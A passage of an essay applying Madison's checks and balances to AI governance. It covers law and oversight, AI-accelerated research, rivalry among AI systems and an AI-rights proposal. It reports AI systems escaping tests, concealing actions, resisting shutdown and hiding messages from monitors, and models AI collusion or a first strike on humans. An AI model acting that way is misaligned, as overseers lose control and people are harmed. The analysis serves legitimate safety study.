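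- installing a copy on other machines;
- keeping the copy running for a long time.

The best models of that time could rent servers and take weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled with businesses' identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI put the success rate of two leading models on its self-replication tests above 60 percent, compared with about 5 percent for 2023 models, though it thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Those results are a year old and predate the models that hacked Hugging Face.

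An escaped copy of an AI system would still need electricity that someone pays for. But people can't withhold support they don't know they are giving, and the owner of a hijacked server may not know the copy is running on it.

### What the law gives the public

A citizen who owns no shares in an AI company and pays for no subscription can influence its models mainly through law. The strongest such law is the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the part of the Act that covers general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and request that a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

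European voters elect a parliament that approves the Commission, which can act against the company that controls an AI model. Madison's definition of a republic allows the people's control to be this indirect. But in the governments he described, each officer has something to hope for or fear from the people who chose him, and an AI model may have no hopes or fears.

American law gives the public less control over AI developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company of OpenAI's size. The final law dropped an earlier version's ban on releasing models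 that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California has had a similar disclosure law, SB 53, since January 2026. These laws help voters and officials find out what a company is doing, but they do not let a state order it to stop.

Legally required disclosure still matters, because without it outsiders know little more than the companies choose to tell them. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the training begin. It still judges that something was delayed, mainly because the company mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law, which was written to protect investors, gave the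 public its best evidence about a safety measure in this case.

The companies have asked for more law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development generally. On the same day, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, beginning with a limit based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for shared rules.

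The argument is sound, even though both companies have commercial reasons to favour rules that bind their rivals. A developer that pauses alone loses ground, so the more closely companies compete, the less willing each will be to use its power over its own models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September, but that would have required rivals to agree, which a law would not.

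### Removal as a threat and as a switch

If the law worked perfectly and a public agency could switch off any AI system within a minute, the public would have great power over these systems, but not the kind of control Madison had in mind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a teacher or a governing party can be in control without the physical means that engineers use to control a nuclear plant. Madison's primary control, dependence on the people, resembles the teacher's because an official who wants to keep his office adjusts his conduct before the public has to act. A switch would work even on a system that has no wants, but only after someone decided to use it.

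In the deterrence formula, V is what an official loses if he is removed from office. For an AI system that is indifferent to removal, V is zero, so even certain detection will not deter it. The developer can still switch it off, which prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. An indifferent system may still behave perfectly well if its training went well, but not because it can be switched off.

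An AI system that is indifferent to removal needs more monitoring than a person does. An official who fears removal behaves better even when nobody is watching, because he can't be sure that nobody is. With an indifferent system, people prevent only the misconduct that they catch in time or have trained out beforehand. OpenAI supervises its most capable models far more closely than voters supervise Congress. It checks them at every step when they use tools, first with automatic detectors and then, if something looks suspicious, with more powerful AI investigators. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models do.

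A system that did care about removal might seem easier to control, because V would be above zero and a high enough chance of detection might deter it. It could care about removal without fearing death or even being conscious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that continued operation can become useful to a system for whatever task it is pursuing, though this need not happen in every capable system.

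But such a system, like a dishonest representative, also has a reason to hide what it does. If it could copy itself or tamper with its off switch, it might avoid removal. In tests, some AI systems have concealed forbidden actions or interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about how much this reveals about the systems' aims.

Human officials can also hide what they do and resist removal, but they face obstacles that an AI system may not. A president who refuses to leave office needs other people's help, and a senator can't rewrite the records of a hundred meetings overnight. Officials also have less reason to resist because they can usually return to a decent life after losing office, while a deleted model has nothing comparable. A developer could store retired models and promise to run them again, but that would reassure a system only if it valued being run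 again and trusted the promise.

For these reasons a developer may prefer to train a model that is honest and does not mind being switched off. If the training succeeds, this is probably the safest arrangement available, but it deliberately gives up Madison's primary control. Safety then depends on having chosen and trained the model well, with the off switch as a backup, and Madison did not trust the selection of rulers enough to rely on it that heavily.

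### Models that help to build their successors

Developers control their models partly because people still do most of the important work of making them, and that is changing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in November 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

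METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research, and that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

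The same investigation includes contrary evidence. Human researchers remain in charge and use the models mainly as assistants. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that is even roughly right, the whole project speeds up by far less than individual people do.

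Outsiders also could not properly check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word, as it previously relied on Anthropic's.

Much of the acceleration in AI R&D comes from unreleased models, so customers cannot punish Anthropic for how it uses them. Laws aimed at models on the market may also be harder to apply to them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. If she is right, Anthropic decides what follows, because it wrote the policy.

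Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. Amodei says the wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is absurdly small. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins to improve itself, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks. The exemption for safety work is hard to police because a better way of training a model to follow instructions can also make it more capable.

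The wait does give people some time to examine a model before it influences the next one, which matters because of the last-term problem. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model is nearly always in its last term. A line of models might avoid this problem, as Ferejohn's parties do, if each model cared about its successors' aims and so had something to lose by misbehaving. But a model that helps build its successor could secretly pass on its own aims without having to earn that through good conduct. People are less likely to notice this when the model does more of the work.

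People also increasingly need AI to supervise other AI. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. Relying on AI monitors may be unavoidable, because people can't review everything that thousands of agents do. But if the monitors share the faults of the models they watch, the staff who can stop a run may never receive an alert.

### Services that cannot run without the systems

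Voters can remove an official with little disruption if someone else can do the job, but removing an AI system could be very disruptive once other things depend on it. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users when its services failed in July 2026. TNW (2026) noted of the outage that losing a chatbot interrupts a conversation, whereas losing an agent in the middle of a task disrupts all the work it was managing. The outage was accidental and temporary, but an agency that shut down a system because it suspected misconduct would cause the same disruption and might not be able to end it soon.

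Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the system running a payment network is misbehaving, and that this would eventually do 100 units of damage. The expected damage from leaving it on is 10 units. If switching it off would do 2 units of damage, they should do so on suspicion alone. If the network has come to rely on the system so heavily that switching it off would do 30 units, they should wait until they are more than 30 percent sure. Heavier reliance therefore lets the same system misbehave more without being switched off, as long as the evidence against it stays ambiguous.

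How hard it is to remove an AI system depends on what could replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself take power away from people, who may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions able to reverse the arrangement. A hospital that keeps paper procedures and practises using them can stop using its software if it no longer trusts it. But keeping staff trained for work that a machine normally does is expensive, and it looks wasteful in any year without an emergency.

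Another company's model could also serve as the replacement. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that the leading companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. That makes it easier to drop one of them today. She doubts this will last if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, because a lead of a few months could then become a huge gap in ability. She also expects people to need AI to protect them from hacking, fraud and eventually weapons that use AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's systems were far ahead, the police and the army might have to rely on that company even to defend themselves against its own systems.

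Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The sales rule would let customers and regulators examine the most important models, but would also spread dangerous abilities. A model trained to obey the law would be harder for a chief executive to misuse, provided outsiders could verify the training. Both rules would need to be in place before the government came to depend on the company, because after that the government could not credibly threaten to switch off the company's systems.

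## Rival AI systems that do not depend on people

People can switch off today's AI systems or replace one company's model with another's, because the systems still depend on people for money, machines and labour. If future systems needed none of these and pursued aims their makers and the public had not intended, a single such system would face no opposition. Several with different aims could at least obstruct one another, as Madison wanted the branches of government to do. Some writers on AI safety propose relying on this kind of rivalry, and a few quote Madison.

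### Three proposals

*Gaming the Future* is a book from the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies emerging technologies. Its chapter on AI, *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, argues against building a single AI system to run the world. People have never agreed on values, so nobody knows what goals to give it. The attempt would also be dangerous before it succeeded, because a nuclear power that believed another country's AI was about to take over the world would have a reason to attack first, even if it was mistaken.

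The book instead favours adding many AI systems to existing institutions. It describes civilisation as a kind of superintelligence, because civilisation combines the knowledge of millions of people through voluntary dealings. One of its models is the American Constitution, which, by the book's account, gave each official only the power the job required, set institutions against one another, and traded speed for safety. AI systems would check one another in the same way. According to a summary in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, the plan also needs strong computer security.

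The chapter and *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann from the same institute, both quote Madison's remark about angels. Both quotations end with the need to oblige a government to control itself. They omit Madison's next sentence, which calls dependence on the people the primary control on government.

The Foresight Institute's book replaces dependence on the people with a rule that all dealings should be voluntary. If AI systems can get resources only from people who agree to part with them, the systems' goals hardly matter. But Madison would have called such a rule a parchment barrier unless something enforced it. The book expects AI systems to keep the rule as long as each is small compared with the rest of the world, because a small system gains from a framework that lets it use everyone else's work. It concedes that this could fail if one system grew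 until the rest of the world was not much bigger.

AI systems would also need a reason to deal with people. *Gaming the Future* suggests comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by specialising and trading for the rest. But this principle does not explain why a strong party would pay for something it could take. The book therefore offers rivalry and some hope of trade, but nothing that would make AI systems depend on people.

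Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested in 1988 that AI systems could control other AI systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), from his newsletter AI Prospects, he divides a large task into parts so that nobody has to trust any one AI system. AI models compete to propose plans and to criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while other systems monitor the work and report to people.

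The usual objection is that the AI proposers and critics would collude. Drexler replies that whether collusion is easy or hard depends on conditions that designers can choose.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to join | Many have to join | Have many different systems propose answers |
| The plot works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Use varied critics, any of which might expose a false answer |
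| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories and aims differ or conflict | Give proposers and critics opposed objectives |
| They can communicate freely | They have few channels | Connect each system to as few others as possible |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each decision stands alone | Use fixed models that do not remember earlier problems |
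| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge | Give each system only the information its task needs |

Some of this is familiar from governments. In economists' models of collusion between branches, two branches that deal with each other only once have little reason to trust each other's promises.

Variety among the critics matters as much as their number. Ten copies of one model may all fail to catch the same false answer, just as copies serving in place of soldiers might all obey the same order.

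Drexler's systems do not depend on people in Madison's sense, since they need not want anything that people could withhold. But under his design people choose the plans, so the rival systems are not in charge. The design does not specify which people, so a dictator could use it as easily as a legislature could. Drexler also warns that whoever deploys AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. The public would have to control the people who choose the plans, by the means it has always used on officials.

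Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, borrow more of Madison's institutions. They treat some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and private enterprises, without claiming that these systems are persons. They define a system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it.

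Under their "Madisonian architecture", local communities could veto the use of an AI system, people could override it in high-stakes matters, and its authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. Independent bodies could demand evidence about AI systems, and the law could bar the systems from deciding criminal sentences or asylum claims. The state would also have its own AI, so it wouldn't rely entirely on companies. Most of the rivalry is between AI and human institutions, although the plan also calls for competing public, private and open-source models.

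This proposal comes closest to an equivalent of government's dependence on the people. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call AI's legitimacy "entirely derivative", because it comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on the systems. If an algorithm has power only because people act on its outputs, they can end that power by ignoring the outputs. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and a public outcry forced the government to drop it.

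But reliance can be hard to withdraw. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also describe a British system that flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. The government paused parts of it, but they say that its underlying logic is still part of welfare administration. And some kinds of power don't need legitimacy. An AI system that controlled weapons and the factories that made them could keep its power even if no one considered it legitimate.

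### Checks that leave people out

Peter McCluskey replied to *Gaming the Future* in July 2022 on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He suggests that AI systems might deal with one another voluntarily, with proper checks and balances, and still behave towards humans as "an unchecked government that has little need for humans". He doesn't predict this outcome, and expects the truth to lie somewhere between Foresight's optimism and the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, though he says he can't tell which is closer.

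He worries mainly that AI systems will cooperate better with one another than with people. He thinks the Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AI systems might send one another precise internal representations of concepts instead of relying on words, as people do, and might settle negotiations in seconds that would take people days.

McCluskey compares this with other unequal relationships. Cats have done remarkably well at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care, but humans can talk to one another and organise to spay them, and cats cannot influence that decision. The Amish get lower medical fees because their communities expel members who sue, which makes their promise not to sue credible. He considers even their position fairly tenuous, because they thrive in North America but could not keep their culture going in Europe.

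Foresight notes that people discourage breaches of contract by refusing to hire anyone who commits them. McCluskey doubts that this would work on AI systems for long. He expects general-purpose AI agents to stop relying on human employers, much as modern people rarely worry about being rejected by a society of foragers. If he is right, AI systems would keep their agreements with one another because they still needed each other's business, but they would have no such reason to keep their agreements with people.

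He also doubts that AI systems and people would agree on what counts as voluntary. For example, the waste heat from enough AI systems could warm the Earth until it restricted biological life, even if none of them attacked anyone. The systems might tell people that this was bad luck, or decide on people's behalf that they would be safer as software.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more certain that rivalry will fail. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a few children who supposedly govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths are split into warring factions, which helps the children. The children also own a chest of treasure, which they use to reward anyone who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this arrangement to last only until the sociopaths can seize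 the chest.

They think that misaligned AI systems would be most tempted to collude if people asked them to help build an aligned superintelligence. The systems would lose their chance to control the future once the work succeeded, so they would look hardest for a way to cooperate with each other just before they finished.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether a society of AI systems would protect human property because it needed its own property rules, and they see no reason why it should. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, because his neighbours don't think the hens own the eggs. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. A law that gave people most of the property would not help if they couldn't enforce it. They compare this situation to a city whose law makes mice the rulers and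 owners while humans do the work, and they expect the humans to end up with the power.

The farmer does feed the hens in return for their eggs, but he does it to get more eggs, and he decides how much to feed them.

### Splitting what people hold

An example with invented numbers, which none of these writers uses, shows the difference between rivalry and dependence. Suppose people hold resources worth 20 units, and two equally strong AI systems could take them. Either system could stop the other, but people can stop neither. If the systems cooperate, each takes 10 units. If one defends the people, the other gets nothing.

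Suppose people can give a system 12 units for defending them, while each system would get 10 by splitting what the people have. Each system would rather defend, and the people keep 8. If the people cannot offer a reward, a system gets nothing for defending them and still gets 10 from splitting, so the people lose everything. The outcome changes only because of what the people can offer, since in both cases the systems have different aims and are just as able to obstruct each other.

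People must also be able to withhold the reward. If the 12 units are part of the 20, as in the children's treasure chest, a defender that has just beaten its rival can take all 20. It will settle for 12 only if it cannot get the rest by force or will need something from people later.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for any number of AI systems. Suppose that people can work with only one of them. That system has productivity κ, and the others, which have to manage without people, have productivity κθ, where θ is less than 1. The systems bid for people's help until winning is worth no more than losing, so people can get a share of up to

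1 − θ.

If an AI system without human help is 70 percent as productive as one with it, people can get 30 percent of the output. At 99 percent, they get 1 percent. Competition between AI systems lets people collect the full value of their help, but it "does not create demand for what humans supply".

Rivalry can therefore be very useful while AI companies need customers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models from several drug companies. Each model's advice serves the doctor's goals, except that it also favours its own company's drug. These biases cancel out, because a sale for one company is a loss for the others. Under conditions like these, the doctor can do as well as with a single unbiased model. But if all the companies shared a bias, such as wanting the doctor to prescribe some drug rather than none, it would not cancel out,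 and adding another company's model would not help. The president and Congress shared such a bias in 1798, when both wanted protection from criticism.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, thinks that rivalry could protect people even from an AI that placed no value on their welfare. In his model, people live under one powerful AI but can move to a rival's territory. If the local AI takes too much, they leave and it loses future income, so it limits what it takes. He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is too short-sighted to care about future income.

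There should be a fourth, that the AI no longer has a use for what people produce. Thompson's example is an AI that makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Their departure hurts the AI if it needs them to mine the zinc, but not if it has its own mining machines, because they leave the zinc behind. Black families' freedom to leave the South did a little to protect their schools after they lost the vote, but only because landowners wanted their labour.

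### Why rivals might protect people anyway

An AI system that needs nothing from people might still protect them from a rival system. In the example, if one system took all 20 units, it would be stronger and might attack the other next. Each system therefore has a reason to guard the people's share, even if it is indifferent to the people.

Suppose that any attempt to take the 20 units without an agreement starts a war that either side is equally likely to win and that destroys 30 units' worth of machines on each side. On average, each side would gain 10 units from the war and lose 30, for a net loss of 20. If they leave the people alone, neither side loses anything. An agreed split would give each side 10, but if the agreement might break down into war, a system should risk it only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the agreement will hold, and should otherwise leave the people alone.

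This benefit is real and could last for years, but it ends when the systems can agree on how to divide what they are competing for and can enforce the agreement. A better way for AI systems to verify one another's promises would be enough to end it, and people might not know that anyone had found one.

Rival AI systems with different aims could still make a deal. They would have nothing to negotiate only if whatever helped one always hurt the other equally. If one wants to build telescopes and the other wants to build ships, each would probably prefer half of the resources to a war over all of them.

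Trust is a more serious obstacle. McCluskey points out that AI systems may not have aims that anyone can write down exactly, and that one system may deceive another about the code it runs. Evolution selected humans for their ability to model each other, but developers probably won't select AI systems for it, so he thinks systems of roughly human ability are unlikely to cooperate this closely. He expects them to take some time to merge their aims, but can't predict how long and is unsure what people would gain from the delay.

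Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to find ways around the obstacle. They might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly build a third system to represent them both. People could not join such a deal because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Foresight's own chapter supports part of this argument. It cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that AI agents able to read one another's code might cooperate where we would normally expect them not to, and it warns that AI agents might "out-cooperate" humans. It also describes an experiment in which one AI system hid insider information about Microsoft in a remark about the weather, and a second system worked out what it meant.

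Drexler's conditions would make such deals harder, but people have to maintain those conditions. McCluskey thinks that the burden is bearable, but that a typical software developer will not bother to meet them. He gives Drexler's ideas a 50 percent chance of giving people enough time to find a more stable solution with the help of advanced AI. The limits on communication may be the hardest to keep. OpenAI's models had broken out of one test environment by the summer of 2026, and companies want AI agents that can use the internet.

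### Systems that care about people, and systems with little power

Some AI systems could care about people. In the example, a system that valued the people's welfare at more than 10 units would defend them without a reward. One such system would be enough if it could stop the other system, so developers have good reason to keep trying to build AI that cares about people, even if they expect many attempts to fail.

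McCluskey imagines an extreme case where a vast number of equally powerful AI systems each have human values with a few random mistakes. If the mistakes were unrelated, they would average out, and the systems would agree on roughly what people want. He calls this scenario wildly optimistic. Developers use similar methods and much of the same data, so their systems will probably have many of the same mistakes.

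Several AI systems that care about people may also leave it to one another to help them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* treats care for humans as a public good among AIs, since a gift from any one of them satisfies every AI that cares. Suppose three systems each value a unit given to people at 0.6 of a unit kept for themselves. Together they value the gift at 1.8, but the giver gets only 0.6 from it and would get 1 from keeping the unit, so none of them gives. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, any that gave anyway would gradually fall behind the others.

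Supporters of rivalry can also argue that we should consider more than two dominant systems. If twenty equal systems split the 20 units, each would get only 1. If a single refusal could ruin the plot, people could save nearly all of the 20 units by giving one system slightly more than 1, compared with more than 10 when there were two systems. But if people can offer nothing, a system still gains more from its 1 unit than from defending them.

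It may also be hard to keep the number of rival systems large, because an AI system could expand by copying itself, without recruiting people who might refuse or warn its rivals. Foresight's condition that every system should be a small player can therefore be met only if someone keeps the systems small and rivals notice each expansion in time.

Drexler's preference for specialised systems helps here, because people's property is of little use to a system that only checks bridge designs. McCluskey thinks that this approach is the more promising one and fits how developers build AI now, but that it would be reckless to assume they will stick to it.

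### What Madison's objection implies

Madison distrusted any power independent of society, even one meant to protect minorities. *Gaming the Future* would replace one such power with many, which is an improvement because one AI system might stop another from carrying out its worst plans. But Jefferson's complaint that many despots would be as oppressive as one still applies, and unlike the elected legislators he was describing, these AI systems would not have to win elections.

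Rival AI systems might well be as neutral between factions as Madison wanted a sovereign to be, and some people might welcome them as judges for that reason. But Madison also wanted the sovereign to be under control. Rivalry would keep any one system from pursuing its interest at the expense of the others, but it would do much less to keep them all from pursuing an interest they shared, such as dividing up what people own.

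Drexler's proposal mostly avoids Madison's objection as long as people choose the plans and the AI systems have no will of their own. Rivalry among the systems is then an auxiliary precaution in Madison's sense, because it supports a control that people already have. *The Digital Gorilla* also keeps human institutions in charge. Its checks should work on AI systems whose decisions take effect only if people accept them, but the objection applies once systems can enforce decisions that nobody accepts.

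Madison called an independent power "at best" a precarious security. McCluskey uses similar words, concluding that checks and balances among AI systems "would at best leave humans in a precarious position" and that people will need other strategies as well.

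## A proposal to make AI systems depend on humans through rights and trade

Rival AI systems would have little reason to protect people who could offer them nothing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026, first version posted in August 2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving them a reason by letting them make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as the law already lets corporations do. An AI system with its own money could buy what it wanted from people, and would then have something to lose by attacking them. Their argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious or to deserve anything, only to pursue goals and respond to incentives.

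### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider a misaligned AI system that can anticipate what people will do and plan accordingly. It has some chance of winning a fight with humans but can't be sure it would win. People could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one could win regardless of the law.

The conflict starts with ownership. Suppose a company's AI system shares 40 percent of the company's goals, and a replacement would share 80 percent. The company will want to delete or retrain the old system, and the law allows this because the system is its property. If the system resists, the police and eventually the army will take the company's side. A system that foresees this has a reason to disable the company first, along with everyone who would help it. The company gets all the benefit of replacing the system, but the rest of humanity shares the risk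 that the system will fight back.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and an AI system. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1,000 each | AI system 5,000, humans 0 |
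| AI system leaves humans alone | AI system 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace is worth 6,000 in total and war only 2,000, because war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. But whatever humans do, the AI system does better by attacking. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they are peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if they aren't. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

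The result depends on the assumption that a side gains more by attacking first than by keeping the peace. If a one-sided attack were worth less than 3,000 to the attacker, peace would be stable once both sides expected it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI system with punishment would not help. If a system expects people to switch it off however it behaves, V (the loss from removal) in the deterrence formula is zero, even if the system minds removal very much. V is also zero for a system that is indifferent to removal.

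A right not to be deleted would work as a remedy only with some payoffs. Suppose humans keep making the system work for them but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The system would then rather obey than fight. But it needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000, or they would rather leave it alone, in which case it attacks. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both. The system would also have trouble believing humans' promise to respect this right, because they could break it and gain back whatever they had given up.

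### How small trades could outweigh a war

Humans and the AI system could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it, because no court would remain if the system destroyed humanity. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary contracts. An AI system needs computing power, which people own, and it might earn some by designing a vaccine. Under present law its customers could refuse to pay it, and its owner could take whatever it earned.

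Suppose each side gains 3 from a completed trade. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so neither side risks trading. If a court can make the buyer pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do better by completing the trade. A successful attack brings 5,000 but ends the game. Trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the attack would have brought.

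Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which makes a gain worth less the longer one has to wait for it. They say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is too optimistic, because if each trade is worth 0.999 of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 today, less than the 5,000 from attacking. For trade to be worth more, its value has to fall by less than 0.06 percent from one trade to the next, which is possible in an economy that fits a great many trades into a year. But a small chance that each trade will be the last has the same effect as discounting, and a growing AI system may well stop needing its partners.

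The last-term problem applies here too, because Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires a game with no known end. If both sides can predict when the AI system will stop needing people, each can expect cooperation to end then. That gives both a reason to stop cooperating sooner, and by the same reasoning trust can break down even now.

Even if trade is worth more than war, each side has to believe the other will trade. A side that tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing, when it would have got 1,000 by attacking too. With these payoffs, if trade is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure the other won't attack. That threshold falls to 50 percent if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17 percent if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to be far larger than 5,000. They would also grant the rights early, while people could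 still safely exploit AI systems, because giving up the profit from exploitation would be a convincing sign that people meant to trade.

Some evidence from human conflicts supports the proposal. It cites research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these groups of people have similar abilities, and neither side could expect to stop needing the other entirely.

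Salib and Goldstein use the Portuguese Inquisition to show why traders need legal protection from violence. The Inquisition took the assets of merchants from converted Jewish families, although Portugal needed their trade, and used the money to find more victims. The Inquisition gained from this even though the country lost. The example also counts against their argument, because their model treats humanity as one player. A company or a government could profit from seizing an AI system's property even if people as a whole would be worse off.

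### Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping people alive

At first, AI systems might trade with people to get resources that people own. Once the systems had bought these, people would have only their work to sell. Why would an AI system that was better at every kind of work hire anyone?

The standard answer is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 10 machines or 10 meals, while a human can make 1 machine or 2 meals. The AI system is better at both. But every meal it makes costs it a machine that it could have made instead, whereas a meal costs the human only half a machine. Both gain if the human sells meals at any price in between, such as 0.75 machines each. (An AI system doesn't eat, but the meals can stand for any service it wants.)

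| | One hour without trade | One hour with trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, which wants 2 meals | 8 machines and 2 meals | 8.5 machines and 2 meals |
| Human, who wants machines | 1 machine | 1.5 machines |

The AI system's superiority does not weaken this argument. If it became a hundred times better at both tasks, making a meal would still mean making one fewer machine. If it improved only at making machines, it would give up more machines for each meal it made, so it would gain even more by buying meals.

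But the human needs energy and land to live. Suppose the AI system could use that energy and land to make 5 meals an hour. It would then gain more by taking them than by trading with the human at any price, because even a human who worked for free would supply only 2 meals an hour.

The AI system might have to fight to take the land, but it would suffer the losses from a fight only once and would gain from the land every hour. If it values a meal at one machine, it is better off by 4.5 machines an hour than it was with trade. At that rate, it would make up for a loss of 4,500 machines in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

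Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. They argue that the outcome depends on which resource AI systems run short of. If it is energy, people use up what the systems most need, and the systems would do better to "let humans starve in the dark". If it is specialised chips, which people don't need to live, the systems might give people energy in exchange for repairing servers and save the chips for more valuable work.

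They add that a powerful AI system might end a shortage of energy, for instance by developing fusion reactors. But it might also end a shortage of chips, and chip factories need energy and land. People's work would keep its value only as long as the scarcest resource was something people didn't need themselves.

People may also remain better than AI systems at some tasks for longer than we expect. Human hands are good at delicate work, and companies may lack the data to train AI systems for certain jobs. Salib and Goldstein think this advantage will probably end eventually.

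### A rule of law among AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about a rule of law among AI systems apply to this proposal too. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine two AI systems agreeing not to touch each other's things without negotiating a trade. The two systems would not need to extend this agreement to humans, who own most of the Earth but could not put up much of a fight. They are also unsure whether there would be several systems to make such agreements, since one might use an early lead to dominate the rest.

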